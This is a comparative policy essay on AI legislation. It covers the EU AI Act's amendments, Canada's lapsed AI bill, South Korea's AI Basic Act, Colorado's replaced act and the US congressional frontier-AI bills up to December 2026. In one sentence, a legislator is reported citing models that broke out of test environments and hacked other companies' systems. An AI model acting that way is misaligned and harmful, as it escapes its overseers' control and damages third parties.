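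Consumer and human rights groups thought the proposal went far beyond technical changes. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay, the weaker duty on staff knowledge and the end of registration for systems that developers considered low-risk. Joshua Franco of Amnesty International argued that the proposal would weaken transparency rules that were already weak. Europe's data protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed the changes to registration and staff knowledge and wanted strict limits on the use of sensitive data. The Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that changes to device law could remove the AI Act's safeguards for patients.

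Parliament and the Council met some of these objections by restoring registration and setting a stricter test for sensitive data. They also added the ban on sexual images, so the Omnibus tightened the Act in one respect. Industry groups thought it eased the rules too little. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, thought the agreement did little to reduce the burden apart from the delay and the machinery change.

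The TÜV Association, whose members test and certify products, criticised the machinery change because it expected separate rules for machinery to fragment the law, create more paperwork and slow work on standards. Its members have a commercial interest in testing, but the concern is reasonable. If several industries had their own versions of the AI rules, a company that sold the same camera system for presses, lifts and toys would again have to follow several laws.

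The delay has effects beyond the new dates, because products already on the market by then are largely exempt. A company that lawfully sells the first copy of its scan program in July 2028 can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Developers change software often, so the exemption may not last long in practice. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

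The delay also affects compensation. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, although the company can try to disprove it. If a newly released program misreads a patient's scan in 2027, the patient will be able to sue its developer under the new rules, provided that the country has implemented the directive. But the AI Act's high-risk duties will not yet apply to that program, so the patient will have to show a breach of device law or prove the defect another way.

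## What do AI bills in Canada, the United States and South Korea show?

Britain's AI bill remains unpublished, and most of the European Union AI Act's problems with older law arose after it passed. Four other attempts provide more evidence: a Canadian bill that lapsed, a South Korean act that is in force, a Colorado act that the state replaced before it took effect, and a group of bills in the United States Congress. They differ in how much they covered and in whether they replaced older rules or added to them. People have given many reasons for their outcomes, some of which fit the dates better than others.

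### Canada: an AI act inside a privacy bill

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-27, which the law firm Gowling WLG describes as three measures in one. The first would have replaced the main federal privacy law for businesses, which was nearly 25 years old when the bill died, according to Fasken (2025), another law firm. The second would have created a tribunal for privacy cases. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have set new rules for AI systems used in commercial activities.

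The AI part was broad but unfinished. Most of its duties applied to "high-impact" systems, but the bill left that term to be defined in later regulations. A company whose program read chest scans could not tell from the bill whether it would have to assess risks, monitor the system and report serious harm. This vagueness was one of critics' main complaints.

In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed the uses he had in mind, including recruitment, health care and policing. His list left out AI that already counted as a medical device, so device law would have continued to govern the scan program. The government could evidently deal with at least one overlap by excluding it, but it proposed this more than a year after introducing the bill.

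The late amendments resulted partly from how the bill began. The law firm McInnes Cooper, in a commentary on Mondaq, recalls that many people were surprised to find an AI act in a privacy bill. The government had held no significant consultation on the act with industry or civil society. The Law Commission, by comparison, had asked for comments on the 1985 draft of the criminal code.

On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and Parliament was prorogued at his request. Prorogation ends the session, and all unfinished bills lapse and must start again from the beginning, as the law firm Blakes explains. A Commons committee was still going through C-27 clause by clause. Committees normally take clauses in order, and the AI act came after the privacy law and the tribunal in the bill. *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost,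 2025) says the bill ended during a "historic bout of political turbulence".

The turbulence explains when the bill died better than it explains why. Ministers had already had two and a half years to pass it, and they could have reintroduced it, as the British government did with the preparatory bill for the Sentencing Code. Canada's Liberals won re-election under Mark Carney in April 2025 but did not revive the AI act that year.

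Combining AI with privacy reform also carried a risk, because a dispute over any of the three measures could delay the others. British ministers took a similar risk in 2025 when they decided to put AI safety and copyright into one bill. In Canada, other rules have partly filled the gap. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* mentions a bill in Ontario, federal rules for government departments and the work of sector regulators.

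### South Korea: a broad law with light duties

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act during a worse crisis than Canada's. The National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol on 14 December 2024 over his brief declaration of martial law. It passed the AI law on 26 December and impeached the acting president the next day. The ruling and opposition parties had agreed on the law beforehand, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The law took effect on 22 January 2026, after another change of president.

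The Act is a general law on AI and, like the EU's, adds to existing rules. It is also meant to promote the Korean AI industry. It applies to companies abroad as well as at home, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Its regulatory duties cover high-impact AI, the most powerful models and generative AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). High-impact uses include loan screening, so a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications must tell customers in advance. A company that publishes AI-made pictures must label them if people could mistake them for real ones.

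South Korea's law imposes safety duties on the most powerful models, which it identifies by technical measures such as the computing power used in training. These duties are expected to reach only a few systems, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. The EU's duties for such models had started in August 2025, so Korean officials' description of theirs as the first of their kind in the world is true only of individual countries.

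Penalties are also small. The maximum fine for failing to label AI-made content is 30 million won, about $20,400. Under the EU's Act, a company that breaks a similar rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that foreign companies with annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won may have to appoint a representative in South Korea. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum labelling fine would be 0.003 per cent of revenue.

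The science ministry, which describes its approach as "minimum regulation", has also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will not normally investigate or fine companies. Most companies therefore face no fines before late January 2027. Start-ups still complained about the burden, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*.

The Korean law, like the Canadian bill, left much of its substance to later rules, so vagueness alone does not stop a bill. The Korean bill had cross-party support and, according to Ynetnews, followed extensive consultation. Its penalties were also far lower than those in the Canadian bill, under which a company could have been fined C$25 million or 5 per cent of its global revenue for the worst offences.

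South Korea still had work to finish after its Act passed, as Europe did. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an analysis by an American research institute, judges that the government made too little progress in 2025 on the lower-level rules and committees that the Act required. In February 2026, when the Act had been in force for about a month, the ministry planned to start a task force to consider revising it, according to Chambers and Partners, a legal publisher.

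### Colorado: an act that never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes it as the first "comprehensive AI law" in the United States. It covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, health care, education and housing.

Suppose a large letting company used software to choose between applicants for a flat. Under the duties listed in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the company would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the software's impact, notify applicants before and after the decision, and use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The developer would have had to share information about the software's training and known risks.

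The Act added these duties to existing discrimination law and dealt with some overlaps, for example by letting insurers follow the state's existing rules on algorithms. One difficulty did come from older law, because the attorney general was to enforce the Act through Colorado's consumer protection statute. Individuals had no right to sue under the Act, but according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), many people feared that private litigants would exploit ambiguities in the text to sue anyway. Legislators could have dealt with that by adding a clause or two.

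Polis signed the Act with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on changes in their regular session of 2025. In a special session that August, several competing bills failed, and the legislature only postponed the Act until 30 June 2026. In October Polis set up a group to work on a replacement.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's for criticism. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the Colorado Act. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised not to enforce the original Act that summer while the state moved to the replacement law.

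On 14 May 2026 Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the old law. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad support for it from both parties. The new law drops the duty of care to prevent discrimination and several other duties (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The letting company will still have to tell applicants that it uses the program and, if they ask, have a person reconsider a refusal. Ordinary discrimination law will still apply. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

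Lawyers disagree about the main cause. A second commentary on Mondaq suggests that Trump's executive order was perhaps the most significant. But the order came more than eighteen months after Polis first asked for changes, so it may have added urgency without starting the retreat. Goodwin also mentions the EU's agreement to delay its own Act, but negotiators reached it only about a week before Polis signed the new law.

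Businesses had objected to the Act from the beginning. Byte Back (2026), another law blog, lists their objections as the Act's breadth, the burden on Colorado companies and uncertainty about how to comply. Breadth probably mattered least, because the new law still applies widely to important decisions (Morrison Foerster, 2026), and the legislature mainly cut what companies had to do.

### Congress and the laws of the states

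The federal government's pressure on Colorado was part of a longer argument over whether federal law should override, or preempt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year halt on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November Republican lawmakers were trying again to preempt state laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

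When Congress decides whether to preempt state law, it chooses between replacing older law and adding to it. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If Congress passed its own reporting rule and overrode California's, a developer would send one report for each incident. If it left California's rule in force, the developer might have to send two, with different contents and deadlines, but Californians would keep any extra protection in their own law.

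In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal rules for the developers of the most powerful models with a three-year override of state laws on model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that the draft did not cover most businesses that only use AI. Earlier attempts at comprehensive rules had all faced political obstacles. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judges it harmful on balance because it would override state laws.

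The two sponsors narrowed the override in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four colleagues, two from each party. According to Lori Trahan's office (2026), a new official in the Commerce Department would write the rules, receive reports of serious incidents and license independent bodies to check developers. The bill would override state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules cover, and would leave alone state laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. Trahan's office said that Public Knowledge, a campaign group that had objected to the earlier draft, supported the bill.

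The sponsors took about seven weeks to decide which older rules would go, though they were sorting whole subjects rather than the individual offences and defences that the drafters of the criminal code had to sort.

The bill did not get a vote even with a narrower override of state laws. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Preemption probably did not hold up all eleven. The Republican majority preferred to promote AI and declined to pass laws restricting it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Meanwhile, the Senate was considering its own draft, which would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe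 models*, citing Reuters).

The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and the proposals changed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main ones. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Rules on release | Status in early December 2026 |
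|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No longer has Obernolte as a sponsor |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | Announced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Discussion draft, published on 2 December |

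None of the three is a comprehensive AI statute, because they cover only the most powerful models and would not regulate, for example, a letting company in Denver.

The SAFE AI Act would change existing law the most, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Jacobs defended the bill by pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. At present, a company attacked in this way would have to rely mainly on state liability law. The bill would give it a federal rule, which might close a liability gap. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

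The sponsors describe the bill as a floor that states can build on (Sara Jacobs's office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Maloy, a Republican, wants Utah and other states to be free to set their own safeguards, so views on preemption do not strictly follow party lines. She is the only Republican backing any of the three proposals. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, and Hashim and colleagues do not explain why he is not sponsoring the revised bill. If he left because it no longer overrides state laws, that change removed one objection to the bill but lost it a Republican sponsor.

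Republican votes will still matter, since Trump can veto bills and overriding him takes two thirds of each house. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse. Senate Democrats are debating how to act quickly in the next Congress, and the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that one senator wants a special committee on AI. Ivan Lawrence suggested something similar for the criminal law at Westminster in 1994.

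### Four cases side by side

The breadth of these laws and bills does not reliably predict what happened to them. South Korea's act covers many sectors and is in force, while the narrower bills in Congress have not passed. The strictness of their duties is a somewhat better predictor. South Korea's duties were light from the start, and Colorado kept a broad law by making its duties lighter.

| | Breadth | Relation to existing law | Outcome by early December 2026 | Documented causes |
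|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | AI in commerce, mainly "high-impact" systems | AI part added to it; the same bill replaced the privacy law | Lapsed on 6 January 2025 | Prorogation, after complaints about vague scope and poor consultation |
| South Korea | Many sectors | Added to it | In force since 22 January 2026, with most fines postponed | Agreement between the main parties |
| Colorado | Important decisions in many sectors | Added to it, with enforcement through consumer protection law | Replaced before it took effect | Cost and uncertainty for businesses, the governor's doubts, federal pressure |
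| US Congress | The most powerful models only | Early versions overrode some state laws; current ones add to them | Nothing passed | Republican leaders' reluctance, disagreement over state laws |

The dispute over preemption is the clearest example of existing law getting in the way of a comprehensive AI statute. But the existing laws were mostly recent state laws on AI, and the dispute was about whether states should be free to go further than Congress. That question did not arise for the criminal code, because one Parliament made the law for both England and Wales.

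Four cases are too few to separate these causes, and the cases are not independent. Legislators in each place knew about the EU's Act, and the federal government was one of the pressures on Colorado. Law firms that advise businesses wrote most of the accounts of Colorado's retreat, so those accounts may give more weight to compliance costs than a tenants' group would. Newspapers and law firms' newsletters seldom report drafting problems, so the shortage of such reports is only weak evidence that there were few problems.
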